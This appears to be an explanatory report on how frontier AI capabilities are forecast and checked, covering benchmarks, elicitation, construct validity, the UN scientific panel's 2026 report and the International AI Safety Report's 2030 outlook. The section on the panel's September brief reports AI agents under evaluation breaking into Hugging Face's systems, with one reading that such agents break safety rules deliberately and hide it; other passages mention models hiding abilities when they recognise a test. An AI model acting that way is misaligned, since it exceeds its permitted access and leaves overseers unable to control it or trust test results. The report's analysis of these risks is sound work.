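# Forecasting and Checking the Progress of Frontier AI as a Task for an Independent Expert Panel

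## What it means to forecast and check AI capabilities

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do in the future. Checking a forecast means finding out whether the estimate and the test results behind it are accurate. Both focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies build. These companies know the most about their own models, but they also sell them, so governments planning for AI increasingly ask outside experts how fast it is improving. One group of such experts, a United Nations scientific panel, reported in 2026.

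The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a newer model scores higher than one tested a year earlier, the two scores begin to trace a capability trajectory, the path over time of what the best systems can do. Other measures also start with people running models on tasks. For example, the research group METR reports the length of task that a system can complete.

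### Four tasks and an invented benchmark

A good deal can go wrong between a pair of scores and a statement like "AI will soon do most routine bookkeeping". Such a statement depends on four separate pieces of work:

- measuring what systems can do now;
- projecting the measure forward;
- validating the measure, which means checking that it captures the ability its name promises;
- comparing past forecasts with what happened.

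In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 bookkeeping problems, the best model solves 30 percent at the end of year one, 45 percent at the end of year two and 60 percent at the end of year three. A panel extends this straight line to forecast 75 percent for the end of year four, give or take five percentage points, and tells its government that machines will soon keep most companies' books.

The measurement may be bad. Perhaps the testers cut every model off after a few minutes, and the year-three model would have solved 80 percent of the problems with more time. The government then has less warning than it could have had, even if the problems are a fair sample of bookkeeping, next year's model scores 75 percent under the same tight limit, and the panel compares forecast and result honestly.

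The testers might instead do their job well while progress slows, so that the result in year four is 63 percent. In that case only the projection is wrong, and the panel finds the error in its own review and publishes it.

Validation failures are the easiest to overlook because they can occur even when every published number matches the forecast. For example, a score may reach 75 percent on schedule, and the panel rightly records the forecast as correct. But the test problems came from a textbook, with complete records and round numbers, and the same models can't cope when firms give them a shoebox of real receipts. The panel has therefore misjudged the models' ability, even though it predicted their score correctly.

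Finally, suppose that during year four the benchmark's owners release a new edition with harder problems. The best model scores 75 percent on the old edition and 58 percent on the new one. Reviewers compare the forecast with the 58 percent and conclude that the panel was too optimistic, even though its forecast for the old edition was correct.

### Why a score does not belong to the model alone

People say that a model "scores 60 percent" much as they say that a lake is 60 meters deep. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts, objects to this way of speaking. A score, on Costa's account, is one observation of a model, with a particular instrument, under particular conditions, on a particular date. In slightly simplified notation:

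*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

*Y* is the score and *θ* is the model's underlying ability, which nobody observes directly. The function *h* represents one version of one benchmark, which turns ability into a score. The score also depends on the prompts and tools that the testers supply (*p*), the computing budget during the test (*r*), the person or program that marks the answers (*j*) and chance error (*ε*). Costa uses the equation, without trying to estimate it, to keep track of what can affect a score. If a score rises from one year to the next but the budget or the marking has also changed, the model may not account for the whole rise.

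The budget alone can greatly affect a model's score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six frontier models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than testers usually allow. They measured the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about as much. On SWE-Bench Pro, which contains software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.

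The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain, because they differed widely between models and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit if any of its repeated attempts was right. In half the runs, the model was told whether each attempt was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 15 points in those runs and 8 in the others. Still, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the rate of progress as well as the level of capability.

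Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools and budgets that bring out what a model can do. Too little effort leaves real abilities hidden, while too much tuning on the test's own questions inflates the result, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that work together on AI testing. NAAIMES therefore suggests using a handful of the questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the rest, left untouched until the end, for the reported score.

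Some of the conditions are outside the testers' control. Two providers can offer a model under the same name with materially different capabilities. A model may also behave differently when something in the task hints at a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. It may recognize the test without mentioning it. For these reasons, NAAIMES wants evaluators to store the model version, provider, exact test code and all settings with each score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government proposal, asks evaluators to disclose enough for outsiders to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it.

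### From a score to an ability

People outside the field generally care about a benchmark only for what it shows about a system's abilities. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

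Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the stored one. Either the task or the metric can represent the phenomenon poorly. For example, some benchmarks borrow questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is little indication of how well a model will handle large numbers.

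Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024, so practice may have improved since, but many familiar trend lines begin with tests from that period.

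One way to look for the problem is to compare how tests rank the same models. If reasoning tests measure reasoning and knowledge tests measure knowledge, the rankings from two reasoning tests should be more alike than the rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed as strongly across supposed abilities as within them. The tests may not be measuring separate abilities, or the same models may tend to be best at everything, in which case the rankings would agree even if each test were excellent. In either case, a panel that reports separate trends for "reasoning" and "knowledge" could be reporting the same trend twice.

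*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* takes a more hopeful view. It argues that many benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, and that psychologists have long had formal models for inferring an ability from a set of imperfect tests. Whether this works for AI depends on what the tests measure in common. If that is mathematical reasoning, the method measures the ability policymakers want to know about, but if it is general competence or skill at taking tests, adding more benchmarks of the same kind will not help much.

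### Projections, conditions and track records

The straight line in the bookkeeping example passes 100 percent before the end of year six, which is impossible. Real benchmarks run into this limit quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recounts the history of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent when the test appeared in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86 percent, close to human experts' 90 percent. Many later models scored in the high 80s. Researchers call this saturation. The test no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another, and a flat line on the chart may hide continuing progress.

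One way around the ceiling on benchmark scores is to combine many benchmarks into one scale with no maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this and extrapolates the past trend to a score of around 4.4 units by October 2028. The paper calls this a naive forecast and points out that AI systems that help with AI research could make the trend steeper.

*Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, defines a forecast as a projection that someone has labelled "most likely". The World Bank adds that projections depend on assumptions, such as those about the economy or technology, that may or may not come true. A conditional forecast includes the assumption in the claim, for example that *if* developers keep increasing training compute at the present rate, the best model will score 75 percent next year. Forecasters like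 to use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, because it depends on hardware and investment, which they can partly foresee.

If a forecast assumes that compute will keep growing, and growth stops and the score stalls, the forecast has not failed, because its condition did not hold. That is fair to a careful forecaster, but a careless one can use it as an excuse. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check whether the condition held, and with training compute they often cannot. Costa looked at 27 closed models, whose inner workings the developers keep private, and found no public compute estimate for 19 of them, including every one from 2026. The sample was hand-picked and does not cover all releases, but the estimates are missing for its newest models, where forecasters need them most.

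Conditions can also make forecasts more useful to governments. Sarma and colleagues argue that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a government decide what to do, and that a forecast of how the chance would change under different policies helps more.

A backtest gives an earlier check on a forecast than waiting for its date to arrive. The forecaster hides the recent data, applies the method to the rest and sees whether it predicts the hidden data. In the bookkeeping example, this would mean using only the scores from years one and two to predict year three. The straight line gives 60 percent, which is right, though one success on three points is weak evidence. Costa asks for a backtest with a frozen protocol, since anyone who already knows the answer can keep adjusting a method until it fits. NAAIMES recommends a similar practice for tests, called preregistration,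 in which evaluators agree on their plan before they collect any data.

Forecasts given as probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance should happen. Judging calibration takes many resolved questions, and researchers grade the answers with formulas known as scoring rules. Sarma and colleagues see two obstacles to judging forecasts of artificial general intelligence, by which they mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It had not arrived when they wrote in early 2026, so nobody could grade forecasters on its date. Also, a good record on short-range, precise questions may not carry over to long-range, vague ones.

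### What "independent" can mean

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. Under this definition, evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time. For an expert panel, it helps to consider separately whether it is independent of developers' money, of governments and of developers' data.

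The most familiar worry is financial conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it was disclosed only on the day OpenAI announced o3's performance. Personal investments matter too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies. For evaluators who work inside a developer, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets minimum terms of full editorial control, disclosure and management of conflicts of interest, and no payment that depends on the result.

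Independence from governments is harder to judge. The United Kingdom commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and many others. According to IISD, a policy institute, the report's secretariat sits within the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Yet the experts had full discretion over the content. Readers have to decide how far this editorial freedom makes up for official staffing. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

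Evaluators also depend on developers for the evidence itself. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computing, funding and model access it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had authority over the design but not over these resources never got beyond partial independence. Several governments divided the work in a similar way when they jointly tested AI agents in 2025. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model.

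A panel of professors who take no company money and answer to no minister may be free to reach any conclusion, but only have the numbers that developers chose to release. An evaluator who works inside a company sees far more, but has to worry about whether the company will let them in again.

### Four questions for every case

A reader can put the same questions to any panel, index or model of AI progress:

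1. **What quantity?** The answer should name the benchmark and its version, how the testers ran the models, and the ability that the score is supposed to represent.
2. **Whose data?** This covers who ran the tests, who paid, and what the developers disclosed or held back. Ten results from one testing program are also weaker evidence than ten from separate ones, because they can share the same mistakes.
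3. **What forecast?** Some bodies only describe the present. Others give a range, a probability or a date, with or without conditions.
4. **What would show it wrong?** For the bookkeeping panel, a best score below 70 percent at the end of year four would do, on the original 500 problems and with the original time limit. For its other claim, that machines will "soon" keep most companies' books, nobody could name such a result.

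## The United Nations scientific panel and its 2026 report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and in July 2026 the panel published its first assessment of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. The panel's 40 members do not run their own tests. The terms that the Assembly gave them determine much of what they can say about AI progress.

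### What resolution 79/325 allows

Those terms are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for a government or an employer, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so after appointment. The resolution does not set rules for what follows from a disclosure, such as when a member must step aside. Nor does it require disclosures to be published, though donations to the panel must be public.

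The panel's job is to produce assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. It must submit one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report to the Assembly each year, and it can add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary.

That wording allows members to compare studies, redo a calculation, reject a weak result or point out that two trend lines share the same data. They can informally consult outside experts, including professional model testers and forecasters. They can also publish their own forecast, as long as they derive it from others' research.

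The panel's members cannot count on seeing unpublished evidence. The Assembly gave them no testing programme or right of access to models, and it did not require companies to answer their questions. If members suspect that a benchmark's testers set too small a computing budget, they have to hope that someone else has rerun the test. The Assembly also did not explicitly ask for forecasts.

The United Nations' *FAQ* about the panel describes the job more ambitiously, calling the panel an "early-warning and foresight mechanism" that helps policymakers anticipate risks. Foresight could mean anything from a list of worries to the probability of an event by a given date, and the resolution lets the members choose.

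### Where the numbers come from

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026. The panel's members first met in March, then divided into seven working groups, only one of which dealt with AI capabilities and their trajectories. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures through May, according to an automatic transcript from UN Transcripts.

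The first chart shows the best published scores on three benchmarks. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 36 percent in 2023 to around 95 percent. On FrontierMath, it rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The panel adapted the chart from data by Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on AI.

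A second chart, also from Epoch AI, shows progress speeding up on two broader measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of roughly 40 benchmarks on a single scale. The best models gained 8.1 points a year on it until April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. The other is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a system can complete, which doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. A third chart, on technology companies' spending and revenue, is also from Epoch AI. The remaining figures are two diagrams and a map, so all the report's charts of change over time come from Epoch AI.

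The report contains no second analysis that would reveal a mistake if Epoch AI has misjudged when or how sharply progress sped up. The caption of the first chart also omits OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems. The charts may still be correct, and a panel restricted to existing research will naturally turn to whoever has collected the most of it.

The report's most widely repeated figure comes from the executive summary, where the members write that "one study" found that the length of "certain software tasks" leading systems can accomplish was doubling every four to seven months. If this continues, they add, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will soon complete tasks that now take programmers days or weeks.

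News coverage can easily omit both qualifications, that the finding comes from a single study and that it covers a narrow kind of task. Le Poidevin reported in a wire story that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months, without mentioning that the finding came from one study. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), which reprints a story by the UN's news service, omits the "if" condition and states that agents "will soon complete" such tasks.

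The second chart suggests that the range runs from a recent fast trend to an older slow one, in which case it is not a margin of error around a single estimate, and a reader has to decide which trend to extend. If a system can now do ten-hour tasks and the length doubles every four months, its successors will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in 16 months. They will take 28 months if the length doubles every seven.

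### Which statements anyone could score

Anyone can check the report's claims about past scores against the published results. Its claims about the future are another matter. The panel sets out three stages:

- **Short term:** larger models, mainstream use of reasoning models, and early agents that handle real-world tasks.
- **Medium term:** AI that can reason about causes, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, and mature tools for understanding what goes on inside models.
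- **Long term:** agents that organize and improve themselves, and an "exponential acceleration of the technology".

None of the stages has a date or a probability. The short-term stage largely described 2026 as it already was. A reader who saw no self-improving agents in 2035 could not tell whether the panel had been wrong or the long-term stage had not yet begun.

The sentence about days and weeks is closer to a forecast because it concerns something METR measures. But it has no date or success rate, and a system that finishes a week-long task half the time is very different from one that nearly always does. It also assumes that task lengths keep doubling, in which case they will reach weeks by arithmetic. The sentence would not be false if the doubling stopped, because its condition would not have been met. To make it a forecast, the panel would have to say how likely the trend is to continue.

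The clearest dated numbers in the report are economic. The panel projects in one caption that the largest cloud companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026, which anyone will be able to check against the companies' accounts. It also cites a survey in which the median forecast for US productivity in 2030 is about 1.2 percent a year, or 1.9 to 2.0 percent if AI advances rapidly. The main text describes this as AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote describes it as total productivity growth. Official statistics will be enough to check the footnote's version. Checking the main text's version would require separating AI's contribution from everything else, so one version could prove right in 2030 and the other wrong.

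Bengio was more open about uncertainty at the launch than the panel was in its report. He said that companies might stop making progress next month, or that AI might speed up its own development, which some people in the industry expect within 18 months to two years. He called himself agnostic and, when asked about the economy, said that nobody knows what AI will be able to do even six months ahead. The report's three stages include no path on which progress stalls, although the panel mentions shortages of energy and good data. The report also omits the future pace of AI progress from its seven examples of areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, which include jobs and the environment.

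The way the members reached agreement may explain part of this. In June, Ressa told the General Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center", and that governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). A floor is useful to a government that wants to know what hardly anyone on the panel disputes, but it makes a poor forecast. A good forecaster's estimates are too high about as often as too low, while a minimum that everyone can accept will tend to be too low.

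### Why measurement lags behind

According to the panel, AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. It says this is partly because developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

Tests of AI models have several limitations. A model may have memorized the answers during training, and leading models already score near the maximum on a growing number of benchmarks. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they use tools and work for long stretches without supervision, and several agents together can fail in ways that testing one agent would not reveal. A model may also hide a dangerous ability if it recognizes that it is being tested.

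Memorized answers make a model look better than it is, while hidden abilities make it look worse. The panel doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so readers can't tell whether the curves in its charts are too steep or too flat. The curve for GPQA Diamond will also soon be useless for tracking progress, because the best models already score 95 percent and have almost no room to rise.

The panel describes three responses. Testers can build environments where systems carry out tasks, but these cost more than a quiz, and few organizations have paid for them. Researchers can study a model's written reasoning or its internal activity, though studying the internal activity of closed models requires deeper access than outsiders usually get. Developers and regulators can track what systems do after release, but no common standard exists for this. At the launch, Ressa put "independent measurement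 access", which the panel also lacks, at the top of her list of needs.

### The evidence dilemma

If measurement lags, policymakers must either wait for evidence or act before they have it. They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, those decisions may come too late to help. The panel calls this the evidence dilemma, a term it takes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also led.

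Jobs are the panel's most concrete example. One study found that employment fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Bengio pointed out that such studies take a year or two, and the models keep improving in the meantime. A government that waits for consistent findings may act too late to help a generation of young workers, but acting now may mean spending heavily on a problem that its own labor market doesn't have.

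Bengio advises choosing policies that work whether AI levels off or keeps improving exponentially. This suits cheap precautions, such as collecting better employment statistics. An expensive precaution, such as retraining a large part of the workforce, is worth the money only if the scenario it guards against is likely enough, and the panel doesn't say how likely any scenario is. The panel's own dilemma is a good reason to try to estimate this, because when firm evidence will arrive too late, a reasoned estimate of probability may be the best a government can have in time.

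### The September brief on AI agents

The panel's first thematic brief was about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released an unedited version of the brief on 21 September and summarized it in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

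The members define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They offer two readings of the incident. The default reading is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more serious reading is that the incident resulted from today's training methods, which can give agents goals of their own and lead them to break safety rules deliberately and hide it.

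The brief distinguishes what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about that outcome as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

This is a clearer separation than the list of stages in July. Investigators can establish what the agents did and which safeguards were missing, while the part about the future remains a set of possibilities. The panel appears to give no estimate of how often such breaches will occur, so what it wrote would be compatible with either no breaches in 2027 or ten. Some claims in the press release are also stronger than one incident can justify, such as the conclusion that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel's better argument is that researchers had previously observed misaligned goals in AI systems.

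### The dispute over the panel's legitimacy

The United States refuses to cede authority over AI to the UN. This is a practical as well as a diplomatic problem for the panel, because the United States has, by the panel's own figures, 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters. The UN answers that the panel has no authority over AI. It sets no rules, enforces no standards and prescribes no policy, and governments discuss what to do at a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Two of the panel's 40 members are American. These arrangements address the fear of regulation by the UN, but they do nothing to get the panel data from American companies.

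Others want the panel to make recommendations too. In June the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and at the launch a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicize the work. He thinks facts and preferences are different things, and that the account of the facts gets worse when people negotiate both at once.

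Governments had some influence over who sits on the panel. More than 2,600 people applied, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 whom the Secretary-General had recommended. The UN says that it assessed candidates on merit, but it also weighed region, gender and nominations from governments. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some say in how the panel is run. The countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel will get its rules of procedure.

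They agreed more readily that technology companies should have no undue influence. Oweke doubts that the panel can avoid such influence, since four of its members work mainly for large US technology firms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless called the panel "fully independent" when he opened the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel defends its independence by saying that each member has promised to take no instructions from any government or other source, and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. Its published donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with no AI developer among them.

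The European Union asked in June how the panel would handle conflicts of interest in practice and how it would show scientific disagreement. The report includes a disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not identify the disputed points or give the number of members who objected. This makes the report less useful for forecasting, because the spread of opinion among 40 experts is evidence of how uncertain the future is.

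Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report defines AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, which leaves out the people who build them. The objection is partly unfair, since the panel states elsewhere that private firms produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025 and make many of the key decisions about them. But it does apply to the three stages, which present AI as advancing by itself, when the pace depends on what companies decide to build and how much they spend.

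### An annual report on a fast-moving subject

The EU also told the panel that AI is changing faster than an annual cycle can follow. The panel's own numbers support this. The July report uses data up to May 2026, and the next one is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it will grow three- to eightfold over those twelve months.

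The panel publishes thematic briefs so that it can respond quickly. Its brief on agents came out in the same season as the incident, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete an assessment cycle. Oweke sees a drawback to this speed, because long cycles give reviewers time to go through the drafts, and the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

Money limits what the panel can do about either problem. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and left the rest to voluntary donors. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them. In June Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, after three days together in Madrid had proved vital to the first report. The panel has to ask for travel money, so it cannot afford to commission its own tests of frontier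 models.

Since September, the panel's work has moved away from the pace of AI progress. A brief on how countries can build their own AI capacity, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarized on 20 November, still touches on measurement. It recommends no single route, but notes that test sets developed with native speakers let countries see how well a system works in their own languages. In July, the panel named topics for further briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but none of the briefs is on forecasting capabilities. Bengio has suggested that the panel might create a formal way to consult outside experts. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a review planned for 2027, during its 82nd session.

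## The International AI Safety Report and its outlook to 2030

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also leads the older International AI Safety Report. World leaders asked for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, because they wanted a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second edition's chapter on what AI may be able to do by 2030 gives more dates and numbers than the UN panel's three stages, so more of it can be checked.

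### Who writes it and who decides

Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text and leads a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists read the team's early drafts. A later draft goes to a group of senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel. A government or international body nominates each member of the panel. Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries plus the UN, the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) and the European Union. The 29 countries include China but not the United States.

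The nominees give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to do with it, so they don't have to search for the common minimum that Ressa described at the UN. Companies that build frontier models can also comment, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition.

Like the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report synthesizes existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Its second edition narrows the focus to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

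### How the outlook changed between editions

The January 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed about the future. Progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

By autumn 2025, the International AI Safety Report's authors had decided that a yearly report was not enough. On 15 October they published the *First key update* (2025), one of two short updates between the editions. Their article in Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explains what had changed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new in January, and nobody knew how much they would matter. By October, millions of people used them every day.

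The source of progress has changed as well as its speed. According to the 2026 edition, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power on each answer. A forecast based on training compute alone would have missed part of this progress.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues find that events have been largely consistent with the rapid trajectories in the first edition. That is true, but the first edition also allowed for slow and extremely rapid progress, so the match is weak evidence that it forecast well. Bengio writes in his foreword that the second edition offers "more specific scenarios and forecasts", which come from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that surveys experts and forecasters.

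### The reasoning in the 2026 edition

The argument begins with three inputs. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

Scaling laws are regular relationships, observed in past models, between a model's size, its training compute and its performance. They have held while models grew a millionfold, but they are not guaranteed to continue. They also predict technical measures rather than usefulness. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

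Some of the edition's figures need careful reading. The chapter's summary says that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says roughly 3,000-fold. Both follow from fivefold annual growth, but the first covers three years and the second five. The chapter also says that if algorithms improve at the top of the estimated range, models could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But the top of that range is sixfold a year, which compounds to about 1,300-fold over four years.

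Bengio and colleagues then consider what could stop this growth:

- **Electricity:** The largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The United States is probably building enough capacity for runs of about 10.
- **Chips:** A new factory takes three to five years to build, but a leading AI company can buy a large share of the existing supply.
- **Data:** The public internet holds about ten trillion tokens of high-quality text, and developers already use almost that much. Images, video and AI-generated data can add to it, though AI-generated data works best where a computer can check the answers.
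- **Money:** A frontier training run costs about $500 million in computing, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue does not follow, companies may cut back sharply.

They conclude that physical limits probably won't stop the growth before 2030, and that a major uncertainty is whether investors will keep paying.

AI could also speed up its own development. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two within the next few years. Skilled generalist forecasters said 8 percent.

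The forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030 comes from a separate trend, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. By METR's measure, leading systems in 2025 could complete tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate. This length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If that continues, systems will complete tasks that take a person several hours by 2027 or 2028 and several days by 2030. Seven doublings take about four years and turn 30 minutes into 64 hours, or eight working days.

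The chapter does not derive this trend from the inputs, so a reader who expects compute to grow half as fast can't work out how much shorter the tasks in 2030 would be. The forecast assumes only that the trend continues, much like the UN panel's sentence about days and weeks. But unlike that sentence, it gives a date, a success rate and a type of task, so it can at least be compared with later results.

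### How the OECD built its scenarios

The 2026 edition describes the wider range of outcomes using four scenarios from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts, extrapolated trends and had an OECD expert group review the result. Their evidence ends in October 2025.

Each scenario describes AI on nine scales, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. Each scale has five levels, and the highest is roughly human performance. The scenarios also use METR's data to estimate the length of software tasks that AI will complete half the time in mid-2030.

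| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumption about task length | Software tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tools that need a lot of human help | Doubles once, then stays flat | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators | Doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Human-level remote workers | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

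The "days" in the last column appear to be 24 hours long, because the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Twenty-four such days are 576 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. The text also mistakenly credits OpenAI's GPT-5 with tasks of 217 minutes, while the paper's table gives 137. The figure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is 2 hours and 17 minutes, which probably explains the mistake. The estimates for 2030 use the correct number.

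Hobbs and colleagues call their 10 percent acceleration "relatively arbitrary", and the date of the fourth scenario depends heavily on it. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3 percent faster.

The OECD paper is also a weaker second opinion than it looks. Bengio was one of the nine experts, and six others were senior advisers to his report. Another worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat. The experts' agreement that all four scenarios are plausible therefore adds little independent support to the 2026 edition, although they disagreed about much else.

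### The outlook against METR's November results

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The 2030 outlook seems to have come true more than three years early.

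The success rates may not match, however. The outlook is for 80 percent success, while METR's best-known figures are for 50 percent, and Faisal doesn't give a rate. In 2025 the best models could do tasks of about 2.5 hours with 50 percent success, but only 20 to 30 minutes with 80 percent. If the working week is a 50 percent figure and the ratio is still about five, models now manage roughly eight hours at 80 percent. The ratio may have grown, since a commenter on the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* noticed the two measures diverging early in 2026, and a ratio of ten would give four hours.

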